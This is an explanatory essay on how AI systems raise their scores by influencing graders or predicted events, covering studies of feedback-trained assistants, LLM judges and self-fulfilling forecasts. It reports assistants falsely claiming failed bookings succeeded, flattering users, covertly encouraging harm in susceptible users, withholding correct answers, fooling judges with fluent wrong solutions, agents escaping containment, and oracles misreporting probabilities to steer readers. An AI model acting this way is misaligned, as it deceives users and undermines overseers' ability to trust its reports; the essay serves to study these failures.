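A model usually knows little about a paid evaluator, but a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has just told it what he wants, and perhaps a good deal about himself. The developer also gets this feedback for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on this kind of feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They again used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users.

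In one of four experimental settings, the assistant tried to book something for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and they couldn't see the tool to check the assistant's answer. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should make the trip.

In two other settings the assistant learned to tell users what they wanted to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It agreed strongly with their political views, however extreme, and encouraged people who said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. A sycophantic answer doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the user already favours it.

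In the remaining setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, but it illustrates how an AI can get higher ratings by changing its graders' state of mind, not just their opinion of the answer.

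The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-style setting susceptible, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the details did not describe them as gullible. A developer reading a hundred random conversations would expect to see two with susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

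Having another language model filter out harmful conversations before each round of training helped only partly. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve scores on standard tests.

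When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Still, a model may learn to exploit a grader without writing down a plan to do so.

The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to give exploitable feedback. The results therefore show what training does if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

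### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some evidence from real use came a few months later, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, fully released by 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

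The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

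The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once, including to memory and training data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. But it does show that if users' approval helps both to train a model and to decide whether to release it, the second use can't correct the errors of the first. The people who objected were testers whose opinions had not been part of either measurement.

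### How persuasive current systems are

The models in the 2024 experiments found ways to please their graders by accident. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of how much a more capable system could influence a grader if it tried. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who talked to an AI, to a human persuader or, for comparison, to a chatbot about something unrelated.

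In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of around 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted people's ratings 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

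The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI was no more persuasive than debaters with extra coaching when it was limited to human length and speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

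People were also poor at noticing false claims. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. An oracle graded on how convincing it is would then gain little by telling the truth.

However, these participants were giving opinions on policies rather than grading answers. They were not paid for being right, and the AI was told to persuade them. A grader who has to find mistakes should be more sceptical, although the evaluators whom Wen and colleagues paid for accuracy still accepted more wrong answers after the AI was trained. The result also suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit how much an oracle may write to its grader. Such a limit would have removed the AI's advantage over the best-coached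 humans in this experiment, but those humans still shifted opinions by almost ten points.

The AI's persuasion also affected behaviour. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, while professional fundraisers from a British firm raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision after about four and a half months. A grader is therefore most easily influenced when he marks an answer straight after reading it. A single conversation is less likely to change his standards for years, but an oracle that talks to him every day can renew the effect.

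### Programs that grade answers

Developers increasingly use language models as graders because they are cheaper than people and can mark millions of answers. A language-model judge doesn't get tired or want flattery as a user might, but it makes errors of its own, and it can grade the same system thousands of times during training.

Some of those errors are crude. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o passed near-empty answers, which contained nothing that could be correct, in up to 35% of cases. Other well-known models were also vulnerable. Retraining judges made them much less likely to pass such answers.

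A grader's misplaced preferences are harder to train away. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which includes writing a legal judgment. An automated examiner gave too much credit for length and correct legal style, and sometimes rated answers with fatal flaws as close to passing. The human examiners disagreed sharply with its marks.

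Training can make such errors more frequent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered primary-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct solutions, and trained on its verdicts. After training, it passed 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20%.

The judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

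(1 − a)f − am

where a is the share of answers that are right, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers that it rejects. The excess can never be larger than 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without showing its working. When the models could reason step by step and got between 76% and 88% of problems right, the excess fell from about 74 points to between 9 and 13.

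As this suggests, better knowledge partly solved the problem for these small models. But *a* in the formula is the share of questions the model answers correctly, which may be smaller than the share it could answer correctly. The value of *a* stays high only if the model gains by answering correctly.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a model that could answer correctly but stopped doing so. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. A model therefore scores higher on average by saying "I don't know" whenever the judge is less than 50% likely to accept its answer, even if the answer is right.

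The 750 training questions produced only twelve correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia, and a judge set to be strict rejected eleven of them. After training, Llama-3.1-8B said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 such capitals that it had known before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked those words, it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. In a separate test with a more lenient judge, they changed only the verdicts on the twelve training answers by hand, and the refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%.

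Yue and Vance also found that some errors gain an oracle nothing on new questions. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised that answer for that question. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. To gain from an error on new questions, the model must be able to recognise from the kind of question or the form of the answer when the error applies. For example, when a judge favoured long answers, models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight training runs.

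Longer written solutions seem to offer more scope for influencing the grader than short factual answers do. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on maths problems with a range of judges, making twelve pairings of model and judge. On problems outside the training set, judges accepted more answers after training in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded this, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one pairing, the judge went from accepting 68% of answers to accepting almost all of them, while accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent solutions with a single error. For example, one solution correctly found the three numbers 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41.

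Wang also repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The larger model improved by about 5 percentage points, so the judge's reward explains that model's earlier lack of progress. The smaller model showed no clear improvement under either reward.

### Stronger graders

These graders may have been too weak. Larger graders should make fewer errors, which would leave a system in training less to exploit.

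*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges learned to get high marks from them but didn't do well when graded by a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with the reasoning judges also reached nearly the highest possible marks, but their ratings from the larger judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

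The larger judge is also a language model, however, so higher marks from both judges could mean either that the answers improved or that they now appealed to both. Zhou found that when training made one judge accept more wrong answers, other judges did too, including judges from different developers and one with 14 billion parameters. A panel of judges helps only where its members make different mistakes. Even a panel of three that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, up from 44%. Yue and Vance had no more success with a majority vote of five judges, which shared the doubts about former states, and Llama lost 95% of those capitals.

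Wang gives the most direct evidence against relying on stronger judges. Within a family of models, larger judges let fewer wrong answers through, but the best one still accepted about half of them by the end of training, compared with 76% to 99% for the rest. All these judges had at most 8 billion parameters, so today's best models may do much better. In *EvilGenie*, a test of whether coding systems cheat, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged only one of the clear cases (*EvilGenie*, 2025) and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of. The researchers add that short contest problems are probably easier to judge than large programs, which others have had less success judging.

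In Zhou's experiment, changing the judge's procedure helped more than changing the judge's size. A judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% for a judge that was only told to recompute the solution. Requiring the judge to commit first during training also prevented the problem from developing.

A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts can't exceed the share of those problems it gets wrong itself. In Zhou's experiment this limit was about 7%. But the limit is 50% on a question that the judge can answer only half the time, and there is no guarantee on one that it can't answer at all. People consult an oracle largely about things they can't work out themselves, so this fix is weakest on the questions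 for which they most need the oracle. The curator in the museum example could write down his own attribution first, but he would then mark the oracle down whenever it correctly disagreed with him.

### Assisted graders

A grader who can't answer a question alone may still be able to judge answers to it with help. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the grader decides between them. If one AI invents evidence, the other has a reason to point this out. Debate therefore works if a false argument is easier to expose than to defend, and if the grader can follow the opponent's objections.

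*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its finding in its title. With human judges, the researchers compared debate with group discussion and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues a case. They grouped participants by whether their prior beliefs were well grounded or mistaken, which matters because a judge who already holds the right belief can reach the right verdict without learning anything from the debate.

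The finding about weaker AI judges matters for training because developers can't have a human judge every answer. The evidence on these judges is divided, since *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit from debate. If an AI judge can't correct itself when it is shown the better argument, a persuasive oracle would have much the same opportunity to gain by influencing it as before.

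A developer could instead reserve human judgement for the answers where it adds most. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who checked factual claims with and without help from an AI model. The model was more accurate than the human raters when it was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. The researchers therefore tested several kinds of help on the 611 claims where the model's confidence was 75% or lower. One was a short debate in which the AI argued for both verdicts.

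This division of labour relies on the model reporting its confidence honestly. Its confidence was well calibrated in the study, but nobody was training the model to avoid the human raters. If an oracle's stated confidence determined whether a person looked at its answer, and people caught more errors than the automatic grader did, the oracle could raise its grade by sounding sure.

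## Gaining by influencing the predicted event or how it is settled

The receipt in the museum example protected the grade because nothing the oracle said could change who had painted the picture. But most predictions are about the future, and the people who read them can often change the outcome. An oracle can improve its score by giving an answer that leads its readers to do something predictable. As with grader influence, even a per-question answerer has an incentive to do this.

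### Predictions that change the odds

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, if the oracle publishes a probability r, people react and the event then happens with probability f(r). For a rain forecast, f is flat. For a forecast of a bank run, f can rise steeply, since depositors who hear that others will probably withdraw their money have a good reason to withdraw theirs first. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the oracle knows f and that whoever sets the scoring rule doesn't.

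A fixed point is a prediction that is still accurate after people have reacted to it, so f(r) = r. If f has no sudden jumps, there is always at least one, because a continuous curve running from r = 0 to r = 1 has to meet the diagonal somewhere. There can also be several. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

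f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

The last term is zero when r is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the fixed points. When the newspaper's forecast is between 60% and 90%, a run is slightly more likely than forecast. For example, a forecast of 80% produces a probability of 82.1%. When the forecast is between 10% and 60%, a run is slightly less likely than forecast, and a forecast of 50% produces a probability of 47.6%.

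The expected Brier loss has the same form as before, with f(r) in place of the true probability q:

f(r)(1 − f(r)) + (r − f(r))²

At a fixed point the second term disappears and the loss is r(1 − r), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Since r(1 − r) is largest at 50% and falls on either side, the fixed point with the smallest loss is always the lowest or the highest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between two others is never the best under any strictly proper rule. They use the quadratic score, a rescaled Brier score that leads to the same choices.

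An oracle that could publish only fixed points would therefore never choose 60%, and the Brier score would give it no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. But an oracle can publish any number, and some other numbers do better:

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
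| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The highest-scoring answer is that a run is certain. This is false, because the bank still has a 5.4% chance of escaping, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easier to predict than at any fixed point. The newspaper could have published an accurate forecast of a 10% chance of a run, and the bank would probably have survived.

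The logarithmic score changes the answer only a little. Its penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%, so the oracle's best forecast is slightly lower, at about 97%. That forecast gives the bank a 94% chance of a run.

### Why the best report is rarely accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two results showing that the bank run is not a special case, even though it has three fixed points and readers who overreact.

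Write S(r, q) for the expected score from reporting r when the event has probability q, with higher scores being better. Their first result covers every strictly proper rule S and every possible fixed point r\* strictly between 0 and 1. For each combination there is a function f, with r\* as its only fixed point, and some other report r′ such that

S(r′, f(r′)) > S(r\*, f(r\*))

The only accurate report is not the best one. The proof uses functions for which a change in the report changes the probability by a smaller amount, so the problem doesn't depend on a self-reinforcing panic.

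The second result concerns how often this happens. Suppose that chance determines how people react, so that f is a random function F. The scoring rule and F have to be smooth, and the possible values and slopes of F have to be spread out, with no particular combination having a positive probability of its own. Then, with probability 1, no report r strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies both

F(r) = r and S(r, F(r)) ≥ S(r′, F(r′)) for every other report r′

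The Brier score shows why. At a fixed point r\*, the slope of the expected loss is

f′(r\*)(1 − 2r\*)

where f′(r\*) is how strongly the probability responds to a small change in the report. Unless this slope is zero, the oracle can reduce its loss by moving slightly in one direction. The slope is zero only if r\* is exactly 50% or if small changes in the report have no effect. Otherwise a small enough lie in that direction always pays, because the gain is proportional to the size of the lie while the penalty, as in the restaurant example, grows only with its square.

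"Almost never" refers to exact accuracy, though, and the best report can be so close to a fixed point that the difference doesn't matter. The theorem also leaves out the many forecasts that have no influence, because a function drawn at random in this way has zero probability of being flat. To estimate the size of the errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible answers and random linear reactions. Under the quadratic score, the best report missed the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average, roughly the effect of moving 7 percentage points from one answer to another. They describe this as a toy setting, and no one has measured f for a real oracle and its readers.

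### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives two simple models in which the size and direction of the distortion are easy to calculate. In the first, which he calls drift, the probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If p is the probability before anyone hears the forecast, then

f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. His example is inflation. If people hear that prices will rise quickly, they buy before their money loses value, and so push prices up. The only fixed point is r = p, unless α is 1.

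Chan also considers audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. Without them, and with α below one half, the report with the smallest expected Brier loss is

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside the range. With a true probability of 70% and a pull of 0.2, the second term is 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067, so the forecaster does best by reporting about 77%. The event then happens with a probability of 71%. The next table gives the same calculation for other strengths of pull.

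| Pull (α) | Best report | Resulting probability | Expected loss (0.21 if honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.2095 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 0.180 |

At a pull of 0.2, the lie improves the expected loss by less than 0.003, about an eighth of what Turtel and colleagues' model gained from training, so a training process might easily miss it among the noise. The readers lose more, because they plan for 77% when the real figure is 71%. The gain grows quickly as the pull increases. At a pull of 0.4, the forecaster announces a certainty and is wrong 18% of the time, but its expected loss is still lower than if it had reported honestly. An obscure oracle probably has a pull close to zero on most public events.

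Chan's second model, reversion, describes forecasts that defeat themselves. If people hear that a candidate is almost sure to win, her supporters may stay at home, and the election becomes closer. Here

f(r) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p, where w = 4(r − 0.5)²

The weight w is zero for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of complete certainty, so the more extreme the forecast, the closer the event comes to a coin toss. Suppose again that p is 70%. Publishing a forecast of 70% lowers the probability to 66.8%, making the forecast inaccurate. The fixed point is about 67.5%. But the forecast with the smallest expected loss is about 65%, which leaves the event's probability at about 68%. The forecaster now understates the favourite's chances because a more extreme forecast would make the result harder to predict.

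A reader therefore can't correct for the distortion without knowing how other people respond. Discounting every confident forecast a little helps her when forecasts fulfil themselves but hurts her when they defeat themselves. Chan proves that under either model, and for any strictly proper rule, reporting p is not the best choice even among nearby reports unless p is 0, 50% or 100%. Which rules reduce the distortion most also depends on f.

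### Changing when a prediction is settled

Besides changing the event itself, an oracle can influence how or when the event is recorded, because its score depends on what someone has recorded by a deadline. Suppose an oracle predicts a run on a bank by the end of June. It could affect whether depositors queue for their money, whether the newspaper used to settle the question calls the queue a run, or whether the run happens in June or July.

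When a question closes matters even to a forecaster who can't change it. Good Judgment Open and several similar websites let people update their forecasts daily, and the sites average the scores over the time the question was open. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this isn't a proper scoring rule. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year and settles as "no". A forecaster states some probability r for the first two weeks and 0 after that.

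If the event happens, the first two weeks are the whole of her score. If it doesn't, they are only 2 weeks out of 52. Her expected loss is therefore

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

which is smallest at r = 0.743. She believes 10% and does best by stating 74%. Doing so reduces her expected loss from 0.081 to 0.026, a far larger gain than in Chan's model with a pull of 0.2, and she doesn't have to influence anyone.

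Many real questions have this shape, because a leader can resign on any day, but we can't be sure they stayed in office until the deadline passes. Sempere and Lawsen thought that the crowd on Good Judgment Open initially gave much too high a probability that the Thai prime minister Prayut Chan-o-cha would leave office before a given date, as the rule would encourage. They don't think the forecasters did this on purpose. They suggest that people can drift into whatever a scoring system rewards without working out why it is rewarded. However, a single question is weak evidence for this.

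Impatience has a similar effect under any rule. On another site, CSET-Foretell, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would soon earn him many points, while a "no" might take five years, by which time he wouldn't care.

An oracle can gain more if it can also move the date of a result, especially if late results don't count, as in Han and colleagues' daily training loop. Suppose an oracle predicts whether a company will announce a profit, and the true chance is 70%. A confident forecast makes a loss more embarrassing to announce, so half the time managers with a loss delay the announcement until it is too late to count. Of the questions that are scored, 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, now settle as "yes". The oracle does best by reporting 82%, which gives it an expected squared error of 0.145, instead of 0.21 without the delays. The companies' results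 haven't changed and the oracle's record looks well calibrated, but a reader who trusts the 82% overestimates the chance of a profit, which is still 70%.

### Changing the record

Changing the record of an event is usually much easier than changing the event itself, and it has the same effect on the score. If an oracle reported a 20% probability for an event that then happened, getting the official source to record that it didn't happen would cut the oracle's loss from 0.64 to 0.04.

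The best evidence that people act on this incentive comes from betting markets, which settle bets according to a published source. Some people try to manipulate these markets without altering the source. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll from an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents before recovering to 70. A political scientist who looked into the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to fool the press and only secondarily to move the market. Another supposed pollster, CSP Polling, kept publishing invented results even after journalists had exposed it. Fake polls like these mislead other bettors, so they could help a forecaster whom a platform compares with the crowd, but they don't change the fact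 that the votes settle the bet.

Three more recent cases do involve the source, and all of them concern Polymarket, a large site where people bet on future events.

In November 2025, Polymarket users had bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket settled such bets using a map published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. The rules of a closely related bet, which the website Struct reproduces, count a particular road intersection as captured if any part of it is shaded red on the map by the deadline, even if Russia later loses it. According to 404 Media, a Russian advance appeared on the map just before the bet settled and then vanished. *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit and that staff removed it before the next day's work began, but it doesn't mention betting.

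Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that $1.3 million was bet on the market, with possible profits of up to 33,000%, and that Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared. The brief edit to the map decided who got the money, but no one has shown publicly that the editor had placed a bet. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website two days after the edit came to light there, and an unnamed source said that he had been fired. 404 Media places the edit hours earlier than the institute does.

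In the second case, Polymarket settled bets on the highest daily temperature in Paris by the readings of an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, those readings suddenly jumped. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that on 15 April the temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's highest temperature would not be 18°C. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, with more than twice the usual volume on each day.

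The French weather agency, Météo-France, complained to the police about tampering. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports speculation among weather enthusiasts that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but no one had confirmed the cause. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a station at another airport. The Paris question is almost the same as the Dallas one from Han and colleagues' program. Anyone may be able to warm the sensor that settles such a question, even though a forecast can't warm a city by 5°C.

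Amateur meteorologists first noticed the readings, along with a businessman whose company uses the station's data for insurance contracts. The airport also relies on the station for safety. When many people use a record for other purposes, more people check it, but tampering with it also does more harm.

In the third case, bettors tried to change the record with words. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent, wrote in a live blog that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. Fabian (2026) describes what followed in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. Strangers wrote to him politely, arguing that the object had been an interceptor fragment. Someone circulated a forged email in which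 he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. Finally, a man who claimed that the report would cost him and others $900,000 sent death threats with deadlines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Washington Post reviewed one of these messages.

Fabian didn't change his report. He had information from the Israeli military and footage of an explosion too large for a fragment. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

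The people in these cases acted for money, and they could do things an oracle can't, such as hold a hairdryer or edit a map. An oracle can influence the record only through its readers. The closest parallel is the polite emails to Fabian, which were plausible text addressed to the person who wrote the record. If a newsroom used an oracle to check its facts, and the newsroom's reports settled that oracle's predictions, the oracle could influence the record just by answering when a journalist asked whether the object was a missile or a fragment.

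An AI that cares only about its score on the current question would have no reason to slant a later answer to improve the grade on an earlier forecast. It could gain only if the forecast itself affected the record used to grade it. For instance, a journalist who had read that a strike was unlikely might be slower to report one. An AI that adds up its scores could use any later answer to improve an earlier grade.

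### Are self-confirming predictions harmless?

One might object that if a prediction comes true, the oracle has told its readers the truth, and how it came true doesn't matter. This objection has some merit. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on them. If the newspaper reports a 90% chance of a run and the chance really is 90%, a depositor who acts on the forecast isn't acting on false information. Some self-confirming predictions are also good for everyone, such as a 10% forecast that keeps depositors calm.

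The objection assumes, however, that the oracle chooses among accurate predictions. An oracle that takes its influence into account usually scores best with a somewhat inaccurate prediction, as the bank example and Chan's models show. In the bank example, the oracle tells depositors that a run is certain when it isn't.

Even if the oracle did restrict itself to fixed points, accuracy wouldn't determine which one it chose. The forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally accurate and have the same expected loss, but the bank probably survives after the first and fails after the second. If the lower fixed point were at 15%, its expected loss would be 0.1275, and the oracle would prefer the forecast that probably ruins the bank, simply because that outcome is more predictable.

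Accuracy can also conflict with usefulness when a warning works. Sempere and Lawsen point out that different forecasts about Ebola may provoke different responses, so the forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a health ministry will start vaccinating if an oracle puts the chance of a large outbreak at 60% or more, and that vaccination lowers the chance from 80% to 20%. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast below 60% makes the chance 80%, and any other forecast makes it 20%. Reporting 80% has an expected loss of 0.52, since the ministry acts and the outbreak probably doesn't happen. Reporting exactly 60% reduces the expected loss to 0.32. The oracle does best by reporting just under 60%, which has an expected loss of about 0.20 and leaves the population unvaccinated.

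When the oracle influences the record, its prediction may match the record but not what happened. The Myrnohrad bet paid out on a map's report of a Russian advance, which the map's publisher withdrew. A forecaster who had predicted that advance would have had an excellent score.

An oracle may still influence events however carefully it words its answers. Chan notes that if every possible forecast changes the probability, the question becomes which influence is best for the user. The newspaper will affect its readers whatever it prints about the bank. But its AI could work out its forecast without considering which reaction from readers would give it the better score.

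## Whether training produces an answerer that seeks these gains

The newspaper's AI would announce that a bank run was certain only if it chose its forecasts for their effect on readers. Whether an AI does this depends on how developers trained it, and researchers disagree about how to predict the result. Some argue that a capable enough system will use influence if that raises its score. Others ask which of the many possible systems the training process would select.

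### Reasoning from the score

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a strong case for reasoning from the score. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a training program makes an AI more likely to repeat whatever earned it high rewards. A simple AI may only learn to associate reward with doing what people ask. But an AI that understood computers could notice that each past success also put a high number into part of a computer's memory. Both explanations fit its history. The paper argues that the explanation about memory is the correct one to generalise from, because an AI that controlled the number would get the highest reward every time. It compares the AI to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub but can simply take the fish once it has grown.

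An oracle's history is ambiguous in the same way. It scored well both by predicting events correctly and by giving answers that matched the record. The two differ only when the oracle can affect the event or the record, so an oracle could behave perfectly throughout training and start steering events afterwards. On this argument, an oracle could seek influence even if training never rewarded it.

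The argument assumes that the oracle is trying to get a high score, rather than just giving the kind of answer that scored well in the past. Some AI agents do seem to pursue goals their developers never gave them. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, points to incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. But those agents could take actions of their own, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a forecaster fitted only to past events.

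### Reasoning from selection

In the discussion of Armstrong's 2019 contest, Christiano called claims about incentives speculative. He wanted researchers to show that some available model has a given property and that training will find such a model, rather than argue that a model trying to get a high reward will have the property because it is the best way to get one. His example of the argument he objected to was that a model won't manipulate people because manipulation doesn't raise its reward, so his objection applies to arguments that an oracle is safe as well as to arguments that it is dangerous.

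Christiano described the normal training procedure as collecting data and then searching for the model that would have predicted those data best. An earlier model's answers may have caused events in the data, but the candidate models' answers did not. The search therefore doesn't reward a candidate for events that its own answers would have caused.

In the bank example, suppose the newspaper publishes a 50% chance of a run for many similar banks, and 47.6% of them suffer one. It retrains its AI on these results, and the AI now reports 47.6%. That forecast leads to runs at 44.6% of the next group of banks. After ten rounds the forecast is down to about 12%, approaching the fixed point at 10%. If the newspaper starts at 70% instead, the forecast climbs towards 90%. The forecast never settles at 100%, which would score best, because a forecast of 100% leads to runs at only 94.6% of banks, and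 the next version of the AI reports 94.6%.

Christiano agreed that the normal procedure converges to a fixed point and asked why that would be bad. For the banks, 90% is clearly bad, but they end up there because of where the forecasts started. Training would have led to 10% just as easily.

The result changes if the newspaper trains its AI by trial and error on published forecasts. Training would try slightly different forecasts, score each one after readers had reacted, and make the better-scoring ones more likely. The AI would therefore learn to influence readers without modelling its effect on them. Near the fixed point at 90%, each extra percentage point lowers the expected Brier loss by about 0.005, so the forecast would gradually rise to 100%. Near 10%, it would gradually fall to about 3%.

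Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives a medical example of the same contrast. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the hospital trains its AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error, the forecast for these patients keeps moving back and forth across 70%. When it is above 70%, they get the extra care and most survive, so training lowers the forecast until they no longer get the care, most die, and training raises it again. An AI that had somehow learned to give the best-scoring forecast would report exactly 70% every time, and none of these patients would get the extra care.

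### What past data leave open

Past data don't determine how an oracle adds up its scores. Rubi and Johannes point out that such data also leave other parts of its policy open. The oracle might consider each question separately or try to improve its whole record. It might aim for the best expected score when it answers, or also use any later opportunity to make its earlier answers come true. It might take account of how readers will react, or be what they call consequence-blind, meaning it ignores any connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting. All of these policies give the same honest probabilities on past data.

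There is a reason to expect training to produce an honest oracle rather than a score-seeking one. Both have to estimate how likely each outcome is. The honest oracle reports that estimate, while the score-seeking one also has to work out which report would score best. When the scoring rule is proper and the outcomes are already fixed, the best report is always the estimate itself. The extra calculation therefore doesn't improve the score in training, and a simpler model without it does just as well.

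This argument is reasonable for a model that has only learned to forecast. It is less convincing for a forecaster built from a general-purpose chatbot, because the chatbot may already have learned from people's ratings to consider how readers will react.

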